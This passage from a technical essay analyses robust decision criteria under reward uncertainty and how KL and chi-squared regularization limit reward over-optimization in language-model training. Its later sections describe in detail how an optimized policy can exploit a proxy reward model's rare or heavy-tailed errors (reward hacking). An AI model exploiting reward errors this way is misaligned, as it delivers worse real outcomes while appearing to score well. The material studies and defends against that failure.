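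Language models offer a larger supply of repeated cases, because people can audit many individual responses. Suppose a reward model gives each response a Gaussian distribution of rewards with standard deviation σ. For the effective reward, the adversary shifts the mean down by σ²/θ, or σ/θ standard deviations. If the errors on n audited responses are independent, the formula for detection errors applies with w = σ/θ, and a 10 per cent target gives

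θ = σ√n / 2.56.

Banerjee and colleagues found a standard deviation of roughly 2 among their reward models. With that value and 100 audits, θ is 7.8 and the effective reward is 0.26 below the mean. But reward models trained on the same data tend to share their mistakes. If all 100 errors were perfectly correlated, the audits would provide only as much information as one, θ would be 0.78, and the deduction would be ten times as large. The audited responses also need to come from the trained model, because reward models disagree most about the unusual responses that optimization produces.

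More audits that agree with the prior justify a higher θ, so the agent becomes less pessimistic as evidence accumulates. Ganguly and Křetínský build a similar adjustment into the planner by making the adversary's budget proportional to the entropy of the agent's current belief, so the budget shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain. The budget limits how far probability may move between outcomes, using a measure of distance instead of the KL divergence. In one example, an agent can sprint or crawl across a bridge, and sprinting is disastrous if the environment is hostile. Whatever the size of the budget, the agent starts to sprint once the probability of a benign environment reaches 0.983. An agent that maximized expected reward would switch at the same point, so in this case the extra caution changes the scores without affecting the decision.

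A fixed θ already provides some of this adjustment, because the allowance θ log(1/p_i) grows as evidence makes a hypothesis less probable. At θ = 10, the agent in the running example switches from Hedge to Bold once the probability of C falls below about 0.018. An agent that maximizes the mean switches at 0.107.

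## Units, zero points and missing hypotheses

The multiplier criterion compares returns across reward hypotheses. It treats Bold's −20 under C as worse than Hedge's 6 under B, and θ only determines how much that difference matters. But a reward function has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every return under C, or multiplying every return under C by a positive number, doesn't change how C ranks the policies, but it can change which policy the agent chooses.

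### Shifting or stretching one hypothesis

Adding 15 to every return under C raises Bold's to −5, Hedge's to 17 and Idle's to 18. At θ = 10, Bold's score rises from 2.91 to 7.76, while Hedge's rises only from 6.33 to 6.95. The agent switches from Hedge to Bold, although Bold still has the lowest return under C.

To see why, add a constant c_i to all returns under each hypothesis R_i. The sum inside the soft minimum becomes

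Σ p_i exp(−c_i/θ) exp(−v_i/θ),

so each constant multiplies a prior probability. Apart from an amount that is the same for every policy, the agent behaves as if its prior were proportional to p_i exp(−c_i/θ). Adding 15 under C has the same effect on its choices as lowering C's probability from 0.05 to about 0.012. Adding anything above about 10.8 makes the agent choose Bold, and subtracting more than about 40 makes it choose Idle. The effect is stronger at low θ. At θ = 1, adding 15 would divide C's weight by more than three million.

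The hard worst case does not use prior probabilities, but it still depends on the constants. Adding 15 to every policy's reward under C changes the choice from Idle to Hedge. The constants do not change how an average over the prior ranks policies, because they add the same amount, Σ p_i c_i, to every policy's mean.

Rescaling the returns under one hypothesis can change an averaging agent's choice too. If we triple the returns under C, Bold's mean falls to 5.8 and Hedge's rises to 6.6, so the agent switches to Hedge. For this agent, tripling C's returns is equivalent to tripling C's prior weight. For a multiplier agent, it is equivalent to dividing θ by three for C alone. Halving C's returns for a multiplier agent with θ = 10 gives Bold 6.66 and Hedge 6.25, which also reverses the choice. Only rescaling all returns by the same factor is sure to preserve the choice, and for a multiplier agent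 θ must be rescaled by that factor as well.

Hansen and Sargent give an example in which one cannot infer scale and probability separately from behaviour. A decision maker uses data to choose between two statistical models, and the value of a correct choice may depend on which model is true. One rule picks the first model 90 per cent of the time when it is true. This rule is optimal for someone who gives the first model a prior probability of 0.68 if the two values are equal, or 0.51 if correctly choosing the second model is worth half as much as correctly choosing the first.

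The data used to learn a reward usually don't determine its additive constant. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard basis for training reward models on human comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same number to every score therefore changes none of these probabilities, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *Helping or Herding?* points out that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, which makes the minimum or median over several reward models meaningless. The soft minimum has the same problem.

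Its remedy is to add a small penalty during training on the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. This assumes that the average quality of the two responses is the same under every model and for every prompt. Comparisons contain no evidence against that assumption. Ratings of single responses, for toxicity or factual accuracy, might contain such evidence because they measure the quality of a response on its own.

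### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the problem of constants while planning with a posterior over rewards. In their method, the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses. The designer writes a set of weights w̃, and the robot infers the true weights w. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment:

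P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × the true reward, on average, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training).

A higher β describes a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then turns this model of the designer into a posterior over w. The normalizing constant is hard to compute because it sums over every reward the designer might have written and requires solving a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible written rewards. The other computes the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, then treats it as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

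Shifting all the features by a constant does not change the posterior, so nothing in the training environment can determine how good one hypothesis's trajectories are overall compared with another's.

The planner samples weights from the posterior and picks the trajectory whose lowest reward over the sample is highest, which is a hard worst case. It can find the lowest reward for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. The per-step version is more cautious because the worst-case reward function can differ between steps.

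Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the trouble with two actions. Subtract the second action's features from both. The second action is now worth exactly zero under every hypothesis, so a worst-case planner takes the first only if every sampled hypothesis prefers it. Subtracting the first action's features instead would favour the first action in the same way. They conclude that rewards need a reference point, and they compared three:

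- the robot's initial state, which makes staying put the default when the reward is very uncertain;
- the average features the robot would see if it optimized the written reward in training;
- a measure of the total reward available under each hypothesis, computed from all possible trajectories.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid world in which the robot should reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In one version, the written reward did not cover lava. In another, two sensors agreed in training but not on lava, which one of them classified as target. In two harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator and saw only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. The designer either fitted the reward directly to the measurements or first trained a classifier for the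 three terrains seen in training.

The experiments scored each method by the share of runs that touched lava. The new method entered lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, except in the classifier version, where every method had difficulty. In that version, the classifier could label lava as target before the planner had assigned it any reward.

The results depended heavily on the planner's settings. Taking the minimum at each step was much more reliable, probably because a sampled hypothesis then needed to be pessimistic about only one terrain, not all of them at once. The average training features worked best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps and expect the best choice to vary by situation. They chose these settings using two of the Lavaland versions before the full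 experiment, so the main results do not show how well a designer would do without such a trial.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists worst-case planning and comparison with baseline features as two ways to be cautious. The two-action example suggests that worst-case planning also needs a baseline.

### Regret against a demonstrator

In imitation learning, the natural reference point is the demonstrator. BROIL, the method in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020), can score a policy by its return under each hypothesis or by its baseline regret, which is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's under the same hypothesis. Subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels any constant specific to a hypothesis. BROIL then maximizes a weighted average of the mean and CVaR of these scores, though Brown and colleagues note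 that the soft minimum would also work.

Brown and colleagues show the difference in a small grid of white and red cells with an exit in one corner. A demonstrator walks to the exit once, over white cells. From some other starting cells, the shortest route crosses red, and the demonstration does not reveal how bad red is. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and optimized for the worst 5 per cent.

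With the same posterior and risk measure, the most cautious policy takes a shortcut through a red cell when scored by plain returns, but avoids red completely when scored by regret. Under some hypotheses, white cells are also penalized and red cells only slightly more, so a long detour over white risks a low return. Regret compares the policy with the demonstrator, who also crossed white cells, so penalties on white partly cancel. Penalties on red count in full because the demonstrator never stepped on red.

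The choice of baseline also changes the scores in the running example. The table gives each policy's score at θ = 10 after subtracting a baseline's return under each hypothesis. It also gives the policy we would choose under the hard worst case.

| Baseline | Bold | Hedge | Idle | Hard worst case picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | −0.09 | 3.33 | 0 | Idle |
| Hedge | −1.67 | 0 | −3.46 | Hedge |
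| Bold | 0 | −2.17 | −5.82 | Bold |
| Best policy under each hypothesis | −3.71 | −2.57 | −6.07 | Hedge |

Adding 15 to every return under C would not change any of these entries. Idle returns 3 under all three hypotheses, so it was already an implicit common reference point in the original numbers.

When the baseline is one of the available policies, the hard worst case replaces it only with a policy that is better under every hypothesis. The soft minimum can replace it with a policy that is worse under some hypothesis. It chooses Hedge over Idle when Idle is the baseline, even though Hedge is worse under C, but it keeps Bold when Bold is the baseline. Regret therefore makes sense when the demonstrator is competent. If the demonstrator is reckless, a disaster that the demonstrator would also have suffered no longer counts as a loss.

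Brown and colleagues also cite work that measures regret against the best policy for each hypothesis. This baseline needs no demonstrator, but it depends on which policies are available. Suppose we add a fourth policy that returns 60 under C and −1,000 under A and B. The agent would never choose it, but adding it lowers every other policy's score under C by 57 and switches the agent from Hedge to Idle. This violates a condition that multiplier preferences otherwise satisfy, that adding an option the agent doesn't choose should not change its choice among the others.

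### A common unit

A baseline fixes the zero but not the unit. If we double the returns under C, we also double every regret under C.

One way to set the unit is to rescale each hypothesis so that its worst available policy scores 0 and its best scores 10. In the running example, this removes the most important information, which is how much more serious a mistake is under C than under B. C's original returns span 23 units and B's span 5. After rescaling, Bold scores 9.18 at θ = 10 and Hedge scores 5.98, so the agent drives across the lava. Equal ranges are appropriate only if the designer thinks the same amount is at stake under every hypothesis.

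The data sometimes provide a unit, though not always the right one. In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of one unit between two scores means that choices split about 2.7 to 1. Reward models trained on the same comparisons therefore share a scale, but it measures how consistently people agree, not how much they care. Nearly everyone may prefer a correctly spelled answer to a misspelled one, which produces a large difference in score over something trivial. Inverse reward design is similarly ambiguous because β multiplies the true reward in its model of the designer, so a careful designer with little at stake and a careless one with a lot at stake would write the same rewards with the same probabilities.

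The problem mostly disappears if the hypotheses disagree about facts instead of values. In another BROIL experiment, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts without knowing exactly what replacement or neglect will cost. All the sampled reward functions use the same unit of cost, so Brown and colleagues could use plain returns. The policy with the lowest average cost never replaced a part, while the most cautious one always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Hansen and Sargent suggest that a utility function with an unknown parameter is often shorthand for a later prize that the model leaves out. If a designer can name that prize, such as the repair bill for a robot that touches lava, all the hypotheses can use it as their unit.

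When the hypotheses disagree about values, a designer can fix both the zero point and the unit by choosing two outcomes on which they should agree. For example, every hypothesis might assign 0 to a parked robot and 10 to a safe delivery along a familiar path. The rest of each reward function then follows from how it compares other outcomes with these two. This is the most defensible remedy when available, but it assumes that the two anchors are equally far apart under every hypothesis. The designer must judge whether that is true, because no demonstration or comparison can confirm it.

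### Hypotheses nobody listed

Even with a common zero and unit, the adversary can only reweight the listed hypotheses, because the KL penalty for giving weight to any other is infinite. Suppose the true reward is D, which no one listed, and under D the longer route is as ruinous as the lava. Hedge's score would not change at any θ.

The soft minimum also doesn't correct errors that all the hypotheses share. If every hypothesis overrates a policy by 5, the policy's soft minimum is 5 too high, whatever the value of θ. The shared error doesn't change how much the hypotheses disagree, so the adversary can't lower the policy's value any further by reweighting them. Ensembles of reward models do share errors in practice.

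Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, for instance, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to what the designer wants. A much larger family of hypotheses helps, but Hansen and Sargent observe that a prior over an infinite-dimensional space of models must give zero probability to a substantial part of that space, and that reweighting the prior can never make that probability positive.

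A designer could add a catch-all hypothesis meaning "something else is true", but would have to make up its return for every policy, and the agent's choice can depend on those numbers. Suppose the catch-all has probability 0.01 and gives 3 to Idle and −30 to everything else. At θ = 10, Hedge scores 3.20, just ahead of Idle. If −30 becomes −31, Hedge scores 2.91 and the agent chooses Idle.

### Penalties around a set of models

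Decision theorists have studied what to do when every model on the list may be wrong. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, distinguish risk within a model, ambiguity about which model is best, and the suspicion that all of them are wrong. They call a model structured if someone has a substantive reason to propose it. Unstructured models lack such a reason and need only be statistically close to a structured one.

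Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci provide axioms for this approach in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. This is the rule mentioned earlier, in which the adversary pays only for leaving a set of structured models, P. With a KL penalty, the criterion becomes

V(π) = min over p in P of [ −θ log Σ p_i exp(−v_i(π)/θ) ].

The rule's value is the lowest of the ordinary soft minimums computed for each structured model. The unstructured models form what they call a "protective belt" around P, the set of structured models. As θ grows without limit, the belt disappears and the rule becomes maxmin over P, which they interpret as the attitude of someone who dislikes ambiguity but does not fear that every model in P is wrong.

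Their axioms involve two rankings. The first is incomplete and places one option above another only if it has the higher soft minimum under every structured model. The second determines actual choices and must rank every option. It must agree with the first wherever the first ranks two options, and must otherwise place a sure outcome above an uncertain one. With some further conditions, these requirements imply taking the minimum over P.

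If θ stays fixed, enlarging the set of models can lower the best attainable score but cannot raise it. A designer who adds a well-motivated model therefore gets a more cautious agent, even though the set now leaves out less. However, according to the paper, a larger set might justify a higher θ, which could reverse the effect.

However, if P is a set of priors over reward hypotheses, the criterion does not help with a missing hypothesis, because the penalty is still infinite for putting any probability on a hypothesis that every prior in P gives zero probability. The other divergences in the paper, including the Gini index that yields the mean-variance rule, are also infinite in this case.

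In economics, the approach can cover unlisted possibilities because the adversary changes the probabilities of outcomes, not just the weights on models. Suppose the listed models have average growth of 1 or 2 per cent a year, and normally distributed shocks with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A model with average growth of 3 per cent is not on the list, but its divergence from the 2 per cent model is finite, at only 0.5 nats per observation, because normal distributions give every growth rate some probability density.

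An ordinary reward hypothesis leaves no such room, because it assigns each outcome one exact reward and any other reward has infinite KL divergence from it. The score with two penalties described earlier doesn't help either, because it changes the odds of the outcomes under each hypothesis but not their rewards.

To carry the idea over, a designer would have to give each hypothesis a margin of error. Suppose the return of policy π under R_i is normally distributed around v_i(π) with standard deviation s(π), and the adversary incurs a penalty of η per nat for changing that distribution. The penalized worst-case return is then v_i(π) − s(π)²/(2η), and the designer can apply the usual soft minimum with penalty θ to these values. At η = 10, a standard deviation of 10 would lower Bold's value by 5 units, and a standard deviation of 2 would lower Hedge's by 0.2.

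This protects against reward functions that nobody has described, but only if the designer knows where the listed hypotheses are likely to fail together. If s is the same for every policy, all the scores fall by the same amount and the agent's choice does not change. The designer cannot set s from disagreement among the hypotheses, because s is meant to cover errors they share. The designer would need some other sign of unfamiliarity, such as how far a policy's outcomes lie from anything in the training data. The designer also has no record from which to calibrate η, whereas an economist has decades of growth figures.

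The adversary can also alter the reward function directly, without a list of hypotheses. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it starts from a single reward function and can change the reward in each state, within a budget. For a given policy, the worst change lowers the reward most in the states the policy visits most often, so a policy that spreads its time over many states loses less. This adversary can produce reward functions that nobody thought of, but it ignores any evidence about which errors are likely.

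## KL-regularized policies and robustness to reward errors

Developers of language models already use a KL penalty, but they apply it to the model's behaviour and not to beliefs about the reward. After fitting a reward model to human comparisons, they usually train the language model to maximize

E_π[r] − β KL(π||π0).

The reward model's score for response y is r(y), often called the proxy reward because it stands in for what people want. The reference policy π0 is usually the model before this stage of training. The policy penalty β is the amount subtracted from the agent's objective for each nat of KL divergence of its policy π from π0. The formulas below are for a single prompt.

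This objective uses one reward function rather than a list of hypotheses, but it still gives some protection against a wrong reward, because adding the KL penalty is equivalent to letting an adversary alter the reward directly.

### The soft maximum

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

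E_π[r] − β KL(π||π0) = β log Z − β KL(π||π*).

The last term is zero when π equals π* and lowers the total otherwise. So π* is the optimum, and its value is

β log E_π0[exp(r/β)].

This is a soft maximum. It lies between the average reward under π0 and the highest reward that π0 gives any chance of.

Replacing θ with −β in the soft minimum gives the same formula. For example, if Bold's returns of 10, 8 and −20 are the rewards of three responses that π0 gives with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the mean reward is 7.8. The soft minimum is 2.91 at θ = 10, and the soft maximum is 8.82 at β = 10. The adversary behind the soft minimum shifts belief towards the low rewards, while the agent here shifts its behaviour towards the high ones, each subject to a KL penalty. Lowering β therefore makes the agent bolder, which is the opposite of the effect of lowering θ.

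Under the policy penalty, unlike the soft minimum, the arbitrary offsets of reward models do not affect the optimal policy π*, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt only rescales Z.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the average reward under π* exceeds that under π0 by exactly β times the sum of KL(π*||π0) and KL(π0||π*). In their experiments on a safety task and a summarization task, PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short of this limit. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from π0 and keeps the one with the highest score, came close. A guarantee that held only for π* would therefore be of little use for models trained in practice.

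### The adversary in the penalty

Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the proxy overstates the reward of response y, so that the true reward is r(y) − Δ(y). The soft maximum is the largest value the objective can take, whatever function stands in the place of r. Putting Δ there gives, for every policy π,

E_π[Δ] − β KL(π||π0) ≤ β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)].

The policy's true return is E_π[r] − E_π[Δ], so

true return ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π||π0) − β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)].

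The first two terms are the training objective. The third accounts for errors in the reward and depends only on their size and how often they occur among responses from π0. The bound holds for any policy, however well it was trained.

If E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] is at most 1, the error costs nothing, and the true return is at least the value of the training objective. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, call the rewards that meet this condition the robust set. (They write the penalty as 1/β.) For a given policy, the worst error in the set is

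Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y)),

which lowers the reward most for the responses whose probability has risen most. With this error, the true return equals the training objective exactly. Maximizing the KL-penalized proxy is therefore the same as maximizing the worst-case true return over the robust set.

Suppose π0 gives three kinds of response. One in ten is good, with a true reward of 1. One in 10,000 is flawed, with a true reward of 0. The rest are plain, also with a true reward of 0. The proxy reward is correct except for flawed responses, where it is 5. At β = 1, the soft maximum is 0.17. The adversary lowers the reward of flawed responses by 4.83 and that of good responses by 0.83, and raises the reward of plain ones by 0.17. All three then have a reward of 0.17, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

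The adversary must raise some rewards to lower others, because the average of exp(Δ/β) under π0 cannot exceed 1. In a grid world with a prize and some water, Brekelmans and colleagues found that the adversary lowered the reward for stepping onto the prize and raised the reward for stepping from the same cell towards the water.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version for any concave objective, which also covers entropy bonuses and imitation learning. The policy that solves the regularized problem is also optimal, without regularization, for the adversary's worst-case reward. This is less informative than the guarantee for the whole robust set, because the worst-case reward can make every policy optimal. It does so in the example, where it makes every response equally good. In problems with many steps, their worst-case reward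 for entropy regularization is the value of the current state minus the discounted expected value of the next. Added up along a path, these terms cancel except for the value of the starting state, so again every policy does equally well.

### Why the robust sets differ

Several researchers who have described this adversary seem to disagree about which reward errors a regularized policy is robust to. Brekelmans and colleagues trace most of the differences to the researchers' different assumptions.

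Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee gave the adversarial interpretation of a single KL-penalized decision in 2014. They pointed out that the agent ends up indifferent between its actions, but did not derive a robust set. Husain and colleagues also have no robust set, because their adversary may choose any reward, subject to a penalty that grows as the reward moves away from the original one.

Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine (2021) derived a set of rewards for an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being random and involves no reference policy. Their condition, Σ exp(Δ/β) ≤ 1, sums over actions without weighting them by π0. Every term must be at most 1, so the true reward can never be below the proxy, and even a perfectly accurate proxy fails the condition. A larger β can also appear to make the policy less robust.

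The paradox comes from a constant in the entropy objective. With n actions, the entropy of a policy equals log n minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy, so the entropy objective is β log n higher than the KL objective with a uniform reference, although both lead to the same policy. True rewards must be higher by the same amount to guarantee this higher value. With four actions, the robust set moves up by 1.4 at β = 1 and by 13.9 at β = 10. Brekelmans and colleagues remove the paradox by keeping π0 in the condition, so that a larger β always enlarges the set.

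Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) worked in the opposite direction, starting from a set of rewards and deriving the regularizer that protects against it. For the KL penalty, their set limits the fall in each action's reward separately, to at most β log(π/π0). This set has the same worst case as that of Brekelmans and colleagues but is smaller, because the latter also includes rewards that fall further for one action and make up for it at others.

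### A rare error

In the example, Δ is 5 for one in 10,000 responses from π0 and 0 for the others. The cost of the error is

β log(0.9999 + 0.0001 exp(5/β)),

which is 0.58 at β = 0.5 and 2.70 at β = 0.25. The table shows what happens to the optimal policy. The reference policy itself has a true return of 0.10.

| β | KL from π0 (nats) | Flawed responses | Proxy return | Cost of the error | Guaranteed true return | Actual true return |
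|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.3% | 0.29 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 4.77 | 57% | 3.06 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 9.21 | 99.99% | 5.00 | 2.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As with an improbable hypothesis under the soft minimum, a rare reward error does little harm until its size approaches a threshold. For an error that affects a share ε of reference responses, the threshold is β log(1/ε). If the error affects one response in 10,000, the threshold is 9.2β, which equals 5 at β = 0.54. The table shows how abruptly the policy changes around that point.

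The protection does not require a prior over reward hypotheses, but it does require that large errors be rare under π0. If one response in ten were flawed, the loss at β = 1 would be 2.76 instead of 0.015. To calculate the loss in advance, a designer also needs to know the errors, and auditing samples from π0 will often miss the ones that matter. In the case where the loss is 0.015, an audit of 1,000 responses has a 90 per cent chance of containing no flawed response.

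Some developers reset the reference during training by periodically replacing π0 with the current policy, which weakens the protection. Two rounds at β = 1 multiply π0 by exp(r) twice, which gives the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. The first round makes flawed responses 125 times as common, so they are no longer rare in the second. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which a KL penalty worked fairly well and adding resets sometimes worked better.

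### Heavy-tailed errors

The guarantee is vacuous if E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] is infinite. This happens at every β when the error has a heavy upper tail, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty itself can fail, not just the bound: if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π0, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π0.

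Their construction shifts a small amount of probability to very large errors. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. A policy that raises the probability of errors above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand increases the average error by about 15, at a divergence of 0.02 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same increase at a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The proxy reward gained per nat has no limit. If the true reward is light-tailed, so small a divergence also keeps the average true reward close to its level under π0, even when the proxy reward rises greatly. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure.

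They do not think training would necessarily find such a policy, since many other policies also score well. They think it is more likely when developers adjust β to hold the divergence near a target, as many do. The agent can then raise its proxy reward by making rare errors more extreme, which uses very little of the allowed divergence.

Light tails restore the guarantee, but a low β is safe only under a further condition, such as independence between the true reward and the error. Suppose that under π0 the two are independent and Gaussian, with variances s² and σ². The optimal policy then has a true return s²/β above that of π0, and the guarantee covers half of this gain. Lowering β always increases the true return in this case, however large σ² is. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no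 upper limit, the true return grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Independence is the doubtful assumption. In the example with flawed responses, the error is bounded, so its tail is as light as possible, but a low β still ruins the policy because the largest errors occur on responses with no real merit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in true reward exactly equals the covariance, under π0, of true reward with exp(r/β)/Z. If the highest proxy scores go to poor responses, this covariance can be negative, and training makes the model worse than π0. Kwa and colleagues also describe an error that averages zero at every level of true quality and has Gaussian tails, but occurs only on responses of middling quality. Selecting ever higher proxy scores then leads back to average quality.

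To see whether real reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also scored 16,000 responses from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked approximately Gaussian, except that the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. The search was far from exhaustive, and samples of this size provide little evidence about events rarer than one in 10,000. But the results suggest that the heavy-tailed failure was not the main problem with these models. In earlier experiments, true quality declined when optimization against a reward model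 went too far, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between error and quality.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance bounds for KL-regularized learning with a misspecified reward model, but assumes that the model's error is bounded at every point and that the noise is light-tailed. It leaves heavy tails as an open problem.

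### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak even for ordinary errors of estimation. They replace it with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π||π0) = Σ π(y)²/π0(y) − 1,

which is the Gini index that gave the mean-variance rule when it served as the adversary's cost. With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the optimal policy is

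π(y) = π0(y) max(0, r(y) − λ)/β,

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this formula to choose among sampled responses without retraining the model.

With the chi-squared penalty, the weight on a response grows linearly with its reward, rather than exponentially as it does under KL. If rewards lie between 0 and 5 and β is 0.5, a KL-regularized policy can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it was under π0, compared with at most 11 times for the chi-squared penalty.

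The corresponding guarantee follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which E_π[Δ] exceeds E_π0[Δ] by at most the standard deviation of Δ under π0 times the square root of χ². Therefore

true return ≥ E_π[r] − (β/2)χ²(π||π0) − E_π0[Δ] − Var_π0(Δ)/(2β).

The loss from the error now depends only on the error's mean and variance. For the flawed responses, it is 0.003 at β = 0.5 and 0.0055 at β = 0.25, compared with 0.58 and 2.70 under KL. It is also finite for the heavy-tailed error in the previous section, because that error has finite variance. The two policies that exploited that error have χ² values of about a million and a hundred million, and the larger value belongs to the policy that is closer to π0 by KL.

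The same β does not mean the same strength under both penalties, so the fair comparison is between the best results each can reach.

| β | KL: flawed responses | KL: true return | Chi-squared: flawed responses | Chi-squared: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.23 | 0.06% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.19 | 0.11% | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.00 | 0.21% | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.50% | 0.995 |

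The KL-regularized policy's true return never exceeds 0.29, whatever the value of β. With the chi-squared penalty, the true return comes within half a per cent of the maximum, because the agent can strongly favour good responses before the flawed ones dominate.

Huang and colleagues relate this to the data used to train the reward model. If the compared responses came from π0, the reward model is accurate on average under π0, and the square root of 1 + χ² limits how much larger its average error can be under another policy. A chi-squared penalty therefore grows roughly in line with how poorly the data cover the agent's behaviour. With this penalty, the learned policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Methods with a KL penalty need data that cover every policy the agent might adopt.

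They illustrate the difference with four possible responses. Response a0 has a probability of ½ under π0 and a reward of ½. Two others have a probability of 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the data may well contain neither, so the reward model may confuse them. The fourth response also has a reward of 0. A sensible agent would choose a0. With n = 1,000 and the two rare responses confused, a KL-regularized policy does 0.03 worse than a0 at the best β (about 0.145), but 0.25 worse when β is half that. A policy with a pure chi-squared penalty does only 0.001 worse at its best β and 0.003 worse at β = 0.05. In this small case, the KL policy can come close to a0, but only if β is chosen precisely. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to rule out every β.

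They also tested the idea on summarization with a one-billion-parameter model. Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which writes the reward as β log(π/π0) plus a constant so that it can train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, χPO, changes this formula to correspond to a penalty combining chi-squared and KL. GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline.

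| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods are indistinguishable at the usual setting (first row). The large differences appear when regularization is weak or training is long. At equal β, χPO also kept the model much closer to π0, so part of its advantage may come from stronger regularization. The experiment shows more clearly that χPO is far less sensitive to the choice of β.

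*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rényi divergence of order α, which approaches KL as α approaches 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The paper proves that, for any α above 1, a limit on this divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward, even for a class of heavy-tailed rewards for which a limit on KL does not. This does not guarantee that the true reward improves. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, higher values of α kept the proxy closer to a separate reward used as a stand-in for the true reward.

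For each prompt, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the upper tail of the rewards is and chooses a penalty between KL and chi-squared accordingly, which it then uses to select a response. It outperformed methods that were always aggressive or always conservative on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. This fits the theory, since selection with a strong penalty misses good responses when the tail is light.

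### Errors that neither penalty detects

The KL and chi-squared penalties depend only on how the probabilities of responses have changed from π0. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes two responses with almost the same estimated reward, where the slightly higher estimate is much less certain. A cautious agent would choose the response with the more certain estimate. If π0 gives both responses the same probability, a policy regularized with either penalty favours the less certain one.

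The chi-squared divergence can serve as a proxy for uncertainty only if the data came from π0. Barla and colleagues point out that the data often come from other models, because developers train small models on comparisons between responses from larger, proprietary ones. A response may then be common under π0 but absent from the data, or the reverse. Their method instead trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses that have high probability under all of them, using disagreement between the policies as a sign of uncertainty.

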